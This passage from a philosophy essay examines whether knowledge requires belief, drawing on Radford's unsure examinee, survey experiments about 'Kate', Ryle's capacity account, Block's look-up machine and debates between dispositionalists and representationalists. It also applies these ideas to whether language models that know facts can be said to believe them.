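Woozley added the last three because of people like the pessimist who claims to know that rain will spoil his fireworks party. He may be quite sure, and it may in fact rain, but he has no evidence and so doesn't know.

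Jayatilleke doubted that knowledge always needs evidence. Self-evident propositions need none, and some people say that the mathematician Ramanujan knew by intuition theorems that G. H. Hardy later proved. Jayatilleke was undecided about Ramanujan, who was certain and was right far too often for luck, but who may not have been able to give the proofs. Even the pessimist might have some evidence. If it had rained on all his previous fireworks parties, he would cite that, and a few more people with the same history might agree with him.

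The charge of circularity concerns the last two conditions. Suppose an honest man says that he has 275 books and that the longest has 268 pages. A listener can work out that at least two of the books have the same number of pages, because there are more books than possible lengths. He knows this without having seen the library, but only because he knows the two figures and knows that the conclusion follows from them. If he merely believed the figures, Jayatilleke argued, he would merely believe the conclusion. "Being right about the evidence" therefore means *knowing* the evidence, and Woozley has used knowledge to define knowledge.

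Woozley might answer that being right about something only means having a true belief about it. That avoids the circle but counts too much as knowledge, since a listener who happened to dream the two correct figures would then know that two of the books match. A better answer is to define knowledge in stages. Defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor isn't circular, because the definition starts from parents. In the same way, a person might know some things without evidence and know others because he has seen that they follow from things he already knows. This definition still needs a separate account of the things he knows without evidence, and Woozley's list doesn't contain one.

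Jayatilleke conceded that a knower need not have gone through the proof beforehand or ever have consciously thought of the premises. He only needs to be able to state them, and show how they support the conclusion, if somebody challenges him. So even on this demanding account, his knowledge of the evidence can be a disposition.

### The unsure examinee

By 1953 Woozley had given up the second condition, that knowing requires being sure. In the sentence that Rose and Schaffer quote, he says that if it did, many candidates at viva voce (spoken) examinations would have been "credited with knowledge which they haven't got". He assumed that the examiners are generally right to give them credit.

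The objection that examiners mark answers and don't care how sure the candidate feels holds for a single question on a written paper. In a viva, though, the examiner can also ask what happened next and who succeeded whom. A candidate who keeps getting it right while doubting every answer has obviously learned something, and it is hard to say what if he doesn't know any history. Woozley's point seems to me sound, but it creates a problem for the other conditions on his list. A candidate who thinks he is guessing doesn't take himself to have any evidence, and he could not meet Jayatilleke's challenge. If he still knows the date, either his evidence must include a book he no longer remembers reading, or those conditions must be dropped too.

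People can also believe something without being sure of it. Most people who walk back to check the front door believe that they locked it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, list Woozley's paper among works that deny that knowledge entails belief, while Rose and Schaffer describe his remark about the viva as an attack on the claim that knowledge requires certainty. The remark supports only Rose and Schaffer's description.

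Colin Radford took the further step in 1966 with the example of Jean, a student who feels quite certain that he knows no English history. When asked for some dates, including the death of Queen Elizabeth I, Jean gets many of them right, although he feels that he is guessing. Surprised, he concludes that he must know some English history after all. Radford thought that Jean had known that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it. He later summed up his reason as "He remembers, so he knows". He explained that "Jean remembers" means that Jean can give the right answers, and that he does so because he once learned them and they stuck.

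Several philosophers reversed Radford's argument and concluded that Jean can't know that Elizabeth died in 1603, since he doesn't believe it. David Armstrong suggested in 1969 that Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs, one that she died in 1603 and one that she didn't. But his main reply, and the one that lasted, was that the case is too unclear to test a theory with, and that philosophers should settle what knowledge and belief are on firmer evidence before deciding what to say about Jean. Radford replied in 1988 that perhaps the case *is* clear, and that his critics had relied on a "restricted diet of examples". If so, people who had never studied philosophy ought to be more willing to agree with him.

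### Asking people who are not philosophers

Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (whose account of belief rests on stereotypes) tested this by offering passers-by on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one of five stories and answered one yes-or-no question, either whether the character *knew* something or whether the character *believed* it. Thirty people answered each version.

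| Story | Said "knows" | Said "believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate has learned the date of Elizabeth's death, panics in the examination, and writes "1603" as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that athletes are as able as her other students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
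| Jamie has just seen a horror film about creatures in taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Tim has ample evidence that his wife is unfaithful, and angrily denies it, even to himself | 87% | 67% |

Across the five stories, 77 per cent ascribed knowledge and 41 per cent ascribed belief. The gap was statistically significant in the stories about Kate, Juliet and Jamie, but not in those about Ben and Tim. A separate group of forty people answered the question in the abstract, and 21 of them said that someone can know a thing is true without believing it.

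Philosophers use "believe" for what most people would call thinking that something is so, so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also tried the word "think". The change made little difference for Ben, Juliet and Jamie, but a large one for Kate. 77 per cent said that she thought Elizabeth died in 1603, while only 37 per cent said that she believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "think" to mean something like "guess", which is possible, since Kate does guess. But "believe" may equally have suggested conviction. In that case the 37 per cent measures how many people took Kate to be convinced, which is consistent with Woozley's point but gives little support to Radford's.

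David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer accept that Kate knows the date and argue that she also believes it. They distinguish an occurrent belief, which is a thought that somebody consciously endorses, from a dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind for endorsement. Knowledge can't require occurrent belief, or people would know almost nothing while asleep. Kate has the dispositional belief, because she learned the date, still has it in memory, and did not write the right year by accident. Her panic masks the disposition without removing it, just as packing keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile.

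Rose and Schaffer first strengthened the evidence against their own view. The earlier survey had asked each person only one question, so nobody had said both that Kate knew and that she didn't believe. Rose and Schaffer asked both questions, and 18 out of 35 people said that she knew but didn't believe. They then changed the belief question to ask whether Kate still believed it, and explained in brackets that believing here meant keeping the information in mind, whether or not she could get at it just then. With this wording, only 9 out of 46 people said that she knew without believing, and 28 said that she both knew and believed.

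This wording comes close to telling people the answer. Joshua Knobe suggested to Rose and Schaffer that participants might be accepting a stipulated meaning that "believe" does not ordinarily have, and they agreed that this was a legitimate worry. Their next version is better evidence because it doesn't define anything. They added a second student, Dave, who had studied with Kate and was asleep in bed during the examination. They first asked whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83 per cent of participants said yes. They then asked about Kate, and 25 out of 53 said that she both knew and believed, 10 said that she knew without believing, and 12 said that she did neither. So a reminder that sleepers have beliefs was enough to make knowledge without belief a minority answer, though about a fifth of people still gave it.

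In a final version, participants were asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 55 per cent said that she both knew it and was so disposed. This helps Rose and Schaffer's case less than they suppose because, as Audi pointed out, a disposition to believe something is not yet a belief. Rose and Schaffer don't observe this distinction, and accept that an ordinary person may have infinitely many dispositional beliefs, including beliefs in arithmetical truths he has never considered. If belief requires so little, it is no surprise that knowing something involves believing it.

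The appeal to masking is plausible for Kate, although the comparison with the glass is not exact, because packing is outside the glass and panic is a state of Kate herself. The panic is temporary, we have evidence of it apart from the missing answer, and we can say what would count against the claim. If Kate still had no idea of the date the next morning, when she was calm, then panic had not hidden it from her.

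Radford's Jean is calmly convinced that he never learned any English history, and no panic or other passing disturbance interferes with his recall of the date. He is also surprised to have got it right. Price thought surprise was about the best evidence of what a person believed, and Jean's suggests that he did not believe his own answer. So even if Rose and Schaffer are right about Kate, Radford's original case is harder for their view, and neither pair of researchers asked the public about it.

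They treat Juliet differently, since her trouble is permanent. They suggest that people disapprove of her prejudice and so are readier to say that she *knows* better. To test this, they replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but does everything she usually does on a Wednesday, which is the actual day. The proportion ascribing knowledge without belief fell from 26 out of 42 to 12 out of 43, and the other answers were scattered. But Juliet sincerely affirms the truth and acts against it, whereas the absent-minded professor acts on the truth and would sincerely deny it. Anyone who gives weight to what people sincerely say should therefore expect different answers about the two, whether or not blame plays a part.

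### Capacities and tendencies

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel use an account of knowledge from a few lines of Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* to explain how someone can know something without believing it. Ryle says that "know" and "believe" are both dispositional verbs, but of quite different types. "Know" is a capacity verb, which we use to say that somebody can "bring things off, or get things right". "Believe" is a tendency verb and does not imply success.

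Someone can have the capacity to do something without a tendency to do it. A juggler who keeps six balls in the air on one attempt in three can juggle six balls, though he has no tendency to succeed. On what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel call the capacity-tendency account, Ben knows that the bridge is closed because he has the capacity to recall it, but he lacks a steady tendency to drive accordingly. Juliet has the capacity to act on her evidence about athletes, but seldom does. Having a capacity probably requires a little of the tendency, so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel make a milder claim than their title suggests. They say that the five characters clearly know and are in between believing and not believing, like Schwitzgebel's student of Spanish, who accepts a mistaken rule but speaks correctly in spite of it.

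The account must restrict what counts as a capacity. Anyone who can write numerals has the capacity to write "1603", and a machine that prints years at random will eventually print it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel accordingly assume that Kate's answer came from "the right kind of trace" of her earlier learning. Ryle similarly thought that we say a child can tell the time only when he regularly gives the time the clock shows, whatever that time is. Naming times at random isn't enough, even if he is sometimes right.

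Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, contrasts two people. One is disposed to tell people things, and is right whenever the world happens to match what he says. The other is disposed to tell people things *because they are true*. Only the second person's disposition explains why he is right. Longworth takes Ryle to mean that belief is like the first disposition and knowledge like the second.

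This leaves the question of what a knower has the capacity to do. Cook Wilson, whose example of the stranger taken for a friend was a problem for the theory of assent, thought that knowing in the fundamental sense is an event he called apprehension, which is roughly being consciously aware of a fact. Someone who knows geometry but is thinking about dinner has a capacity to apprehend geometrical facts when he turns to them. On this view apprehension has no parts, so belief can't be part of it, and Cook Wilson wrote that "the man who knows does not believe at all what he knows".

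The young Ryle largely agreed. He later described himself as having been a "Fidgetty Cook-Wilsonian", and Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, notes that he was still writing in 1945 of a reasoner who "is knowing" rules of inference, as though a person could be in the middle of knowing something. By 1949 he still held that knowledge is a capacity, but no longer a capacity for acts of knowing, which he dismissed as inventions that philosophers had hidden in the knower's "secret grotto".

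Without the event, something else has to unify knowledge, or it looks like a collection of unrelated abilities. John Hyman and Michael Kremer read Ryle as having an answer, and Longworth develops it with an example of Jennifer Hornsby's. A friend who wants to keep Edmund away from the middle of a pond tells him that the ice there is thin. The friend doesn't know whether it is. Edmund believes him and keeps to the edge, and the ice happens to be thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he *believes* that the ice is thin, but not because it *is* thin, since he would have done the same had it been a foot thick. To be guided by the fact itself, he would have to know it. On this reading, knowledge is a capacity to act, think or feel in the light of a fact. The capacity concerns how a person does things, so it may show in anything he does.

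Longworth doubts that this defeats Cook Wilson. He grants that whoever acts in the light of a fact must know it, but it doesn't follow that knowing the fact *is* the capacity to act in its light. Aristotle compared knowledge with sight, which enables people to do many things but is itself only a capacity to see. Cook Wilson can likewise say that knowledge is only a capacity to bring facts to mind, and that people use other capacities to act on them. Most of what people know plays no part in what they are doing at the moment, and they can't act in the light of a fact they can't recall. Longworth leaves the dispute open. He also notices that someone may be able to act on a fact without yet knowing it. If it is raining and I am indoors with the curtains drawn, I can easily look out and take an umbrella, but until I look I don't know that it is raining and am only able to find out.

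Kate's case is hard to fit into either philosopher's account. She isn't aware of the date as a fact, so her answer is not an act of apprehension. It also isn't clear that she writes "1603" in the light of the fact that Elizabeth died then, because she thinks she is guessing. She may still have the knowledge, as a juggler with a broken wrist may still know how to juggle. But her correct answer would then result from her knowledge without being an exercise of it, and examiners who accept the answer as a sign that she knows the date would be relying on a connection they can't see between the two.

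### Defining belief by knowledge

If knowledge is a capacity in its own right, one can try to explain belief in terms of it. Antognazza (2020), in *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*, quotes Hyman's 2017 definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act, think or feel as one normally would if one knew it.

Hyman's definition improves considerably on Braithwaite's "as if it were true". Price's audience would have behaved no differently if Vladivostok had been a village, but if they had *known* that it was one, they would have said so when the subject came up. The man who mistakes a toadstool for a mushroom at breakfast is no longer a counterexample either, since a man who knew that toadstools are poisonous would have made the same mistake. The definition still has the dependence on other beliefs and desires that Chisholm pointed out, but it avoids one circle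 if we can say what knowledge is without mentioning belief. Hyman thinks we can, by defining knowledge as the ability to be guided by facts.

The definition doesn't guarantee that someone who knows something also believes it. Usually a person who knows something will behave as people who know it normally do, and will therefore believe it. But Kate, pencil in hand, is not behaving as people who know the date normally do, and Jean never does. The word "normally" allows both of them to know without believing.

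Timothy Williamson also puts knowledge first, but he still holds that knowing entails believing. For him, believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it, and knowing is the best kind of believing. Antognazza holds that knowledge and belief exclude each other, as do Cook Wilson and a long tradition that she traces back through Aquinas to Plato. On this view, to know is to have the thing itself present to the mind, as in seeing, while belief is what we make do with when we can't see.

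People say "I don't believe it, I know it", which seems to support Antognazza. Rose and Schaffer give the usual reply, that the remark corrects an understatement. Someone can likewise say "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it", though having all of it includes having some. Antognazza says that she is describing states of mind, not the use of English words. But her "belief" is then narrower than the dispositional state that Price and Schwitzgebel describe. A skater who can see that the ice is thin skates carefully and warns his friends, as Ryle's believer does. A dispositionalist has no reason to deny that he believes the ice is thin just because he can see that it is.

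### From what a model knows to what it believes

All this bears on an argument that many people find natural when they first use a chatbot. The thing evidently knows a great deal, so it must have beliefs. Set out in full, the argument is:

> A language model knows that Elizabeth I died in 1603. Anything that knows something also believes it. So the model believes that Elizabeth I died in 1603.

Radford's examinee casts doubt on the second sentence. The first appeals largely because people learn things from language models, but this is poor support for it. People learn train times from a timetable and a tree's age from its rings, without supposing that the timetable or the tree knows anything. Even when the source is a person, the listener may learn more than the source knows. The library owner in Jayatilleke's example gives two figures, and his listener learns from them that two of the books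 must be equally long, even though the owner may never have noticed this.

The listener needs a source that is reliable on the point in question and a good reason to rely on it. A model could meet that standard whether or not it knew anything. It could also know things that its users can't learn from it. Suppose a shop's instructions to its chatbot include the release date of a new telephone and an order to keep the date secret. The chatbot never reveals the date, but it also never offers to deliver the telephone before then. Customers can't learn the date by asking, but the chatbot's conduct fits it, which on Ryle's account would count in favour of saying that the chatbot knows the date.

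Random variation in a model's answers also separates the two questions. Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times, each in a new conversation, when an obscure bishop died, and it gives the right year sixty times and various wrong years the other forty. Sixty is far too many for luck, so there is some reason to credit the model with a capacity to get the date right. A user who asks only once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong year, stated just as confidently as the right one, so he can't properly claim to know the date even if the answer he gets is right. A second user, who asks the same model a hundred times and takes the most common answer, may be able to claim to know it if he has found that this method generally works.

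It is much less clear whether such a model *believes* the right date, since it gives another two times out of five. Rose and Schaffer could call the wrong answers a case of masking. They would then need to say what does the masking, as they do with Kate's panic, and one candidate is the partly random choice of tokens. A program that always took the most likely token might produce the right year every time. But if it still produced wrong years, or if slightly rewording the question brought them back, this explanation would fail.

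A good record of right answers is not enough for knowledge, because the answers must be right for the right sort of reason. Training makes a model's predictions fit its texts, whether the texts are true or not. This doesn't rule out knowledge, since a schoolgirl who learns the date from a textbook would also have learned a misprint, and we still say that she knows it. If the people who wrote the texts had consulted the records, there is a chain from the event, through the writers, to the model's answer. If they were repeating an unchecked story that happened to be true, the model is in Edmund's position on the pond. So we have to ask topic by topic whether a language model knows things. Before it searches, a model with access to a search engine resembles the man indoors with the curtains drawn, who can find out whether it is raining but doesn't yet know.

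Suppose, though, that the model does know that Elizabeth died in 1603. The conclusions we can draw about belief depend on what we mean by "know". If we mean only that the model has retained the information and can usually produce it, the first sentence of the argument is easy to accept. But Kate and Jean also know the date in that sense, and whether they believe it is in dispute. Rose and Schaffer would say that the belief still follows. On their definition it may, but the belief would be little more than the stored information, and we could not infer from it that the model will rely on the date when nobody has asked for it.

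If "know" means that the model can be guided by the fact in whatever it is doing, the step to belief is far more secure, but the first sentence is much harder to establish. Someone would have to find out, for instance, whether the model questions the date of a letter from Elizabeth marked 1605 when the user has only asked for help with the spelling, or objects to a plot in which she receives an ambassador the year after her death. Ryle would have counted these as signs that the model believed she died in 1603, so an investigator who had established knowledge in this sense would already have the evidence for belief and would not need the argument.

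## Whether belief needs an inner cause as well as a pattern of behaviour

Ryle's skater warns his friends because he believes that the ice is thin. If the belief produces the warnings, it apparently can't consist in giving warnings, skating warily and so on, since nothing produces itself. This is the main objection to dispositional accounts. Those who press it conclude that a belief is something inside the believer that causes the pattern of behaviour, much as a virus causes a fever.

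A dispositionalist can answer that the skater's belief is a standing readiness to give warnings, which he had before he spoke, and that people often explain events by dispositions. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of a glass, which may break because it was fragile. He adds that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause. For example, the slope of a curve can increase because the equation is exponential.

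Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and that a readiness to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a mental representation. If the dispositionalist says that the disposition's underlying basis does the causing, they answer that this basis must consist of representations. They think it can't be neural, because nobody has found a type of brain state that goes with a given belief. And if beliefs cause nothing, they argue, the dispositionalist can't explain inference, in which believing one thing leads a person to believe another.

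Comparing belief to the fragility of a glass does less to settle whether belief needs an inner cause than it seems to. A blow can make a fragile glass break, and the sight of a friend stepping onto the pond can likewise make a skater who believes the ice is thin call out a warning. The man beside him sees the same thing and gives no warning, and everyone agrees that something inside the skater explains the difference. Dispositionalists can also accept that this something varies from one brain to another, just as rubber and steel springs are both elastic despite their different structures. They and their opponents disagree about whether an inner cause of a particular kind is part of what it is to believe.

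### Four views of what must be inside

In an example of Schwitzgebel's, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. According to a dispositionalist, she believes there is beer in the fridge if she has enough of the dispositions that go with that belief, whatever it is inside her that supports them.

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that a person has whatever beliefs and desires would best explain and predict her behaviour on the assumption that she is rational. They assign these beliefs and desires together, to fit her conduct as a whole, but they require no more inside her than dispositionalists do. To show how little that is, Schwitzgebel imagines something made of solid balsa wood that always behaves exactly like a person who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. Such a thing is presumably impossible, but if it existed, interpretationists and behaviourists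 would have to say that it had that belief.

Functionalists also require Cynthia to have an inner state that plays the right causal role. Seeing bottles in the fridge tends to produce this state, and together with a wish for beer it tends to send her to the kitchen. The earlier definition of the belief that it will rain, in terms of two states X and Y, was a simple example. It doesn't matter what the states are made of, but the balsa wood fails the test because it has no separate states to play the different roles.

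Representationalists also require the inner state to have the right content. Jerry Fodor held that Cynthia's mind contains something like a sentence in a "language of thought", with parts that stand for beer and the fridge. The same parts can occur in other thoughts, and the same sentence can serve as a belief, a hope or a fear, depending on how her mind uses it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum combine a view of this kind with psychofunctionalism, the view that it is up to cognitive science, rather than common sense, to find out what role makes a representation a belief.

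### Stoics who never show their pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam described a community of "super-spartans" or "super-stoics" who have learned never to wince or cry out. They feel pain as much as anyone else but mention it only in a calm voice. Putnam then imagined people who neither show pain nor admit to it. To make the story testable, he supposed that scientists in the far future could decode waves from the brain into a person's unspoken thoughts, which would reveal the pain. He concluded that pain causes the usual dispositions to groan and flinch, rather than consisting of them.

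Believing that Rome was founded in 753 BC doesn't usually feel like anything, whereas a stoic's pain still hurts, which is why we are sure it is there even when he shows no outward sign of it. Suppose a spy believes that a bridge is mined and has resolved never to let anyone find out. He says nothing, but he silently works out that the convoy will be late, and he is astonished when a lorry gets across. An account that counts private inferences and surprise among the signs of belief can easily accommodate this case, because the spy's resolve masks only the outward signs.

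If the man lacked the private signs of belief too, he would not take the bridge to be mined in any of his plans, would not be surprised to see the lorry cross, and would have nothing to tell us even if he no longer had a reason for secrecy. It is hard to see why anyone would still say that he believes the bridge is mined, whatever sentence might be stored in his brain. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about a creature built as much like us as possible that thoroughly lacks the dispositions. Putnam's example therefore counts against defining belief by outward behaviour alone, but not against the wider dispositional account.

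### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine that would converse sensibly but, he argued, have no intelligence. He started from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. Block imagined programmers who write out every possible hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them all in a machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the reply recorded there. When the judge types a second remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

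The machine's conversation is as good as its programmers could make it, but the machine only looks up stored replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge types only 1,000 characters, each chosen from 30, there are 30^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^1477, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because behaviourists were analysing a concept, and an analysis has to hold in every possible case.

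Anyone who defines belief purely by behaviour has to accept that a table with an entry for every series of sights and sounds that could fill a lifetime would believe things. One might object that the original machine lacks a thinker's dispositions, because it falls silent after an hour and can't discuss that morning's news. But the objection fails against the bigger table, which wouldn't run out after an hour and would already have replies for whatever the news turned out to be, even though the programmers fixed them all beforehand.

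A functionalist can deny that Block's look-up machine believes it will rain, because the functionalist definition of that belief requires two states, each with its own causes and effects, and the only thing that changes in the machine is its place in the stored conversations. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block also imagined a body controlled by a crowd of tiny people in its head, each following a simple rule, who together go through the same changes of state as a human mind. Some functionalists accept that this creature would have a mind, on the ground that inner differences don't matter if they make no difference to actual or potential behaviour. But that reasoning also applies to the look-up machine, which has the right behaviour. These functionalists can still say the creature has a mind, but only by appealing to how the tiny people are organised.

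### Two findings from psychology

Block's machine suggests that some ways of producing behaviour are too crude for belief, but it doesn't show which way is the right one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychology has made considerable progress on that question, at least for human beings.

One of their examples is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent a long time on the dull task of turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell people waiting to take part that the task was fun. The participants paid $1 later rated the task as more fun than those paid $20 did, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards simply made people like things. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but $1 was not. The participants paid $1 thought of themselves as honest, and now had evidence that they had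 lied for almost nothing. This conflict, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, was unpleasant, and they resolved it by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that beliefs are real inner states that obey their own laws. Much of the process seems to be unconscious. When people rank a set of record albums and then choose between two they liked about equally, they tend to rank the chosen one higher and the other lower afterwards. This happens even with amnesiacs who can't remember making the choice.

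The experiment with the knobs gives weaker support to stored representations than to the claim that beliefs affect one another. In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation, on which the participants work out what they think of the task from what they have just seen themselves do. A participant who praised it for only a dollar infers that he probably liked it. Price thought people discover their own dispositions in this way. Even if dissonance is the right explanation, a dispositionalist can restate the law as one about what happens to people whose dispositions conflict. He would still have to explain why the law holds, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that he can't.

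Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence about inference bears more directly on how the mind stores its thoughts. In an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, and people responded more quickly to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. If people had merely associated the two digits, the effect might be expected to work in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws the inference automatically from the form of the sentence, and so must represent the sentence as having parts arranged in a certain way.

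This is good evidence that some unconscious thinking uses structured representations. It is less clearly evidence about belief, since a person can read a rule about digits and be quicker to follow it without believing that it is true of anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that beliefs are one kind of thought, so whatever explains thoughts in general will explain beliefs too.

### An alien tax attorney

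Schwitzgebel's main answer is that findings like these show how belief works in human beings, not what belief is. His *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024) introduces Rudolfo, a visitor from Alpha Centauri who eats oak trees whole, naps at the bottom of lakes and works as a tax attorney. Rudolfo files his clients' forms by April 15, tells people that this is the deadline, and worries when a client seems likely to miss it. The question is whether he believes that taxes are due on April 15.

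Someone who identifies belief with a certain inner architecture has to decide whether we must dissect Rudolfo to find out whether he has beliefs. If we don't have to, the right dispositions are enough for belief, and the architectural requirement is unnecessary. If we do, nobody yet knows whether Rudolfo believes anything about taxes, which seems absurd. And if dissection showed that he lacked the architecture, we would just need a new word, such as "belief*", for what he has in common with human attorneys. Schwitzgebel thinks the new word would be more useful, and that "belief*" is probably what people meant by "belief" all along.

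Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not accept this division of labour. They hold that we learn what a thing is from scientists' best explanations, so if representations explain the central features of belief, beliefs are representations. This is how chemists found out that water is H₂O. But "extravert" doesn't seem to work like "water", and Schwitzgebel thinks "believer" is more like "extravert". An extravert is anyone who acts and reacts as extraverts do, whatever their brain is like.

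Rudolfo is a convincing case against requiring believers to have a human architecture. But we accept him as a believer partly because we assume that something suitable goes on inside him. If dissection revealed Block's table, enlarged to cover a lifetime, many people would take back what they had said about his beliefs. Schwitzgebel could agree with them on the ground that a table has no feelings, although he stipulated that Rudolfo has them. Someone who doesn't want to rely on feelings could instead rule out a few ways of producing the behaviour without insisting on any particular one. This requirement wouldn't be trivial, and we could apply it without dissecting everyone we meet, since the table would be too large to fit in a head.

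### Whether each belief has its own pattern

Moore and Botterill attack the stereotypes themselves, arguing that most beliefs have no typical pattern of behaviour. Their argument rests on the point that what people do about a belief depends on what else they think and want, which critics had already used to charge dispositional definitions with circularity. For example, most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates thought so and drank it.

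They allow that some beliefs come close to having a stereotype. The beliefs that it is raining and that there is beer in the fridge are convenient examples, because most people want much the same things where rain and beer are concerned. But the belief that it is 6.30 a.m. leads one person to get up to catch a train and another to go back to sleep, and its effects on a battlefield are unpredictable. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly leads people to do anything. How much a belief affects behaviour also depends on circumstances. A geologist's belief that there is lithium in the rocks of an old tin mine may have no effect on what she does now, but it will have a large effect if battery makers run short of lithium.

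Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief is a piece of information, and that it doesn't incline anyone to act until it combines with other states of mind. Defining belief by its usual effects would be like defining the distance between two places by how long it takes to travel between them, with an exception for people who limp.

Schwitzgebel can agree that the effects vary, because the dispositions he describes are conditional on what the person wants. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but she might put on a pair to get rid of a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts that disposition as part of her belief that they are hideous. For the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, Moore and Botterill consider only what a believer would say, and they call the resulting stereotype "lamentably thin". It is much thicker if we include inference and surprise. A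 believer will also conclude that Napoleon died on an island, and will be surprised if a guide shows her a room in Paris and says he died there.

Still, the objection is partly right. Nobody learns a separate list of dispositions for each belief. We can add the guide in Paris to the list, or the unwelcome suitor, because we know what the belief is about and can work out what would follow from it. The belief's content explains why these dispositions belong together, so a dispositional account is incomplete if it can't say how a believer's states come to have content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a related complaint, that a belief can be true or false but it is unclear how a disposition could be. But this doesn't show that each belief must be stored separately. A traveller can use a railway map to work out how to get from any station to any other, although nobody has written the journeys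 down one by one.

### A billion beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, finds it incredible that each belief is stored separately. He argues against a strict representationalism which holds that, in ordinary cases, anyone who believes something has a representation with exactly that content, the representation is either present or absent, and specific representations cause each reasonable action.

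When Cynthia goes to the kitchen, we can describe her belief in many ways. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, and that there are at least three cheap bottles in the usual place. If the descriptions can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and location, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. On the strict view, there is a fact about exactly which of the corresponding representations got her off the couch. Schwitzgebel thinks this is no more plausible than supposing that one exactly correct sentence states the cause of the First World War.

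It is just as hard to believe that all these representations exist. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) observes that if Cynthia had stored only 1 per cent of them, she would still have ten million representations about some beer. Representationalists have usually replied that people store a few core beliefs and hold the rest tacitly, meaning they can quickly derive them. Schwitzgebel objects that this counts too many things as beliefs, because people can also quickly derive things that, in Audi's terms, they are only disposed to believe.

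Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could find out which beliefs are the core ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that reaction times would help, since using a stored belief should generally take less time than inferring a new one. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree with that faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127. They admit that the comparison can mislead, because recalling an old password may take longer than working out something easy for the first time. Schwitzgebel replies that it would be hard to separate the time people spend on inference from the time they spend understanding the question.

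His remaining problem for representationalists is in-between cases, such as a half-forgotten telephone number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a representation may be fully stored but hard to retrieve, and Moore and Botterill agree.

These arguments count strongly against the idea that each belief is a separate stored sentence, but less strongly against the idea that belief involves representations. Moore and Botterill themselves think that people store information in many formats, including maps, images and memories of how things taste. A good mental picture of the fridge could underlie thousands of Cynthia's beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel replies that a picture rich enough to do that would also contain plenty that she doesn't believe. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he said that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could one day point to a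 structure and say that anyone who has it believes that her daughter is at school. The example of Rudolfo suggests that he wouldn't need to, because such a discovery about human brains would not settle what an alien believes.

### Hacker on the wrong kind of answer

All these philosophers assume that belief is some kind of state or disposition and argue about which. In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, P. M. S. Hacker denies that it is either.

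He takes the typical mental states to be moods and spells of emotion or concentration. Sleep ends a bout of anxiety, and a visit from a friend may interrupt it, but neither ends or interrupts a belief. A person can be tired of being depressed, but not of believing that Paris is in France. Someone who isn't sure whether he is depressed thinks about himself and how he has been feeling, while someone who isn't sure whether he believes that a shop is open thinks about the shop.

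Hacker grants that beliefs have something in common with dispositions, but he thinks the differences show that beliefs are not dispositions. A disposition is a disposition *to do* something, whereas a belief is a belief *that* something is so. Human dispositions are traits such as tactlessness or cheerfulness. No one can have such a trait for only five minutes, or without ever showing it, but people can hold a belief briefly and never express it. When we say that a man left early because he believed the road was closed, we are giving his reason for leaving, not attributing his departure to his character.

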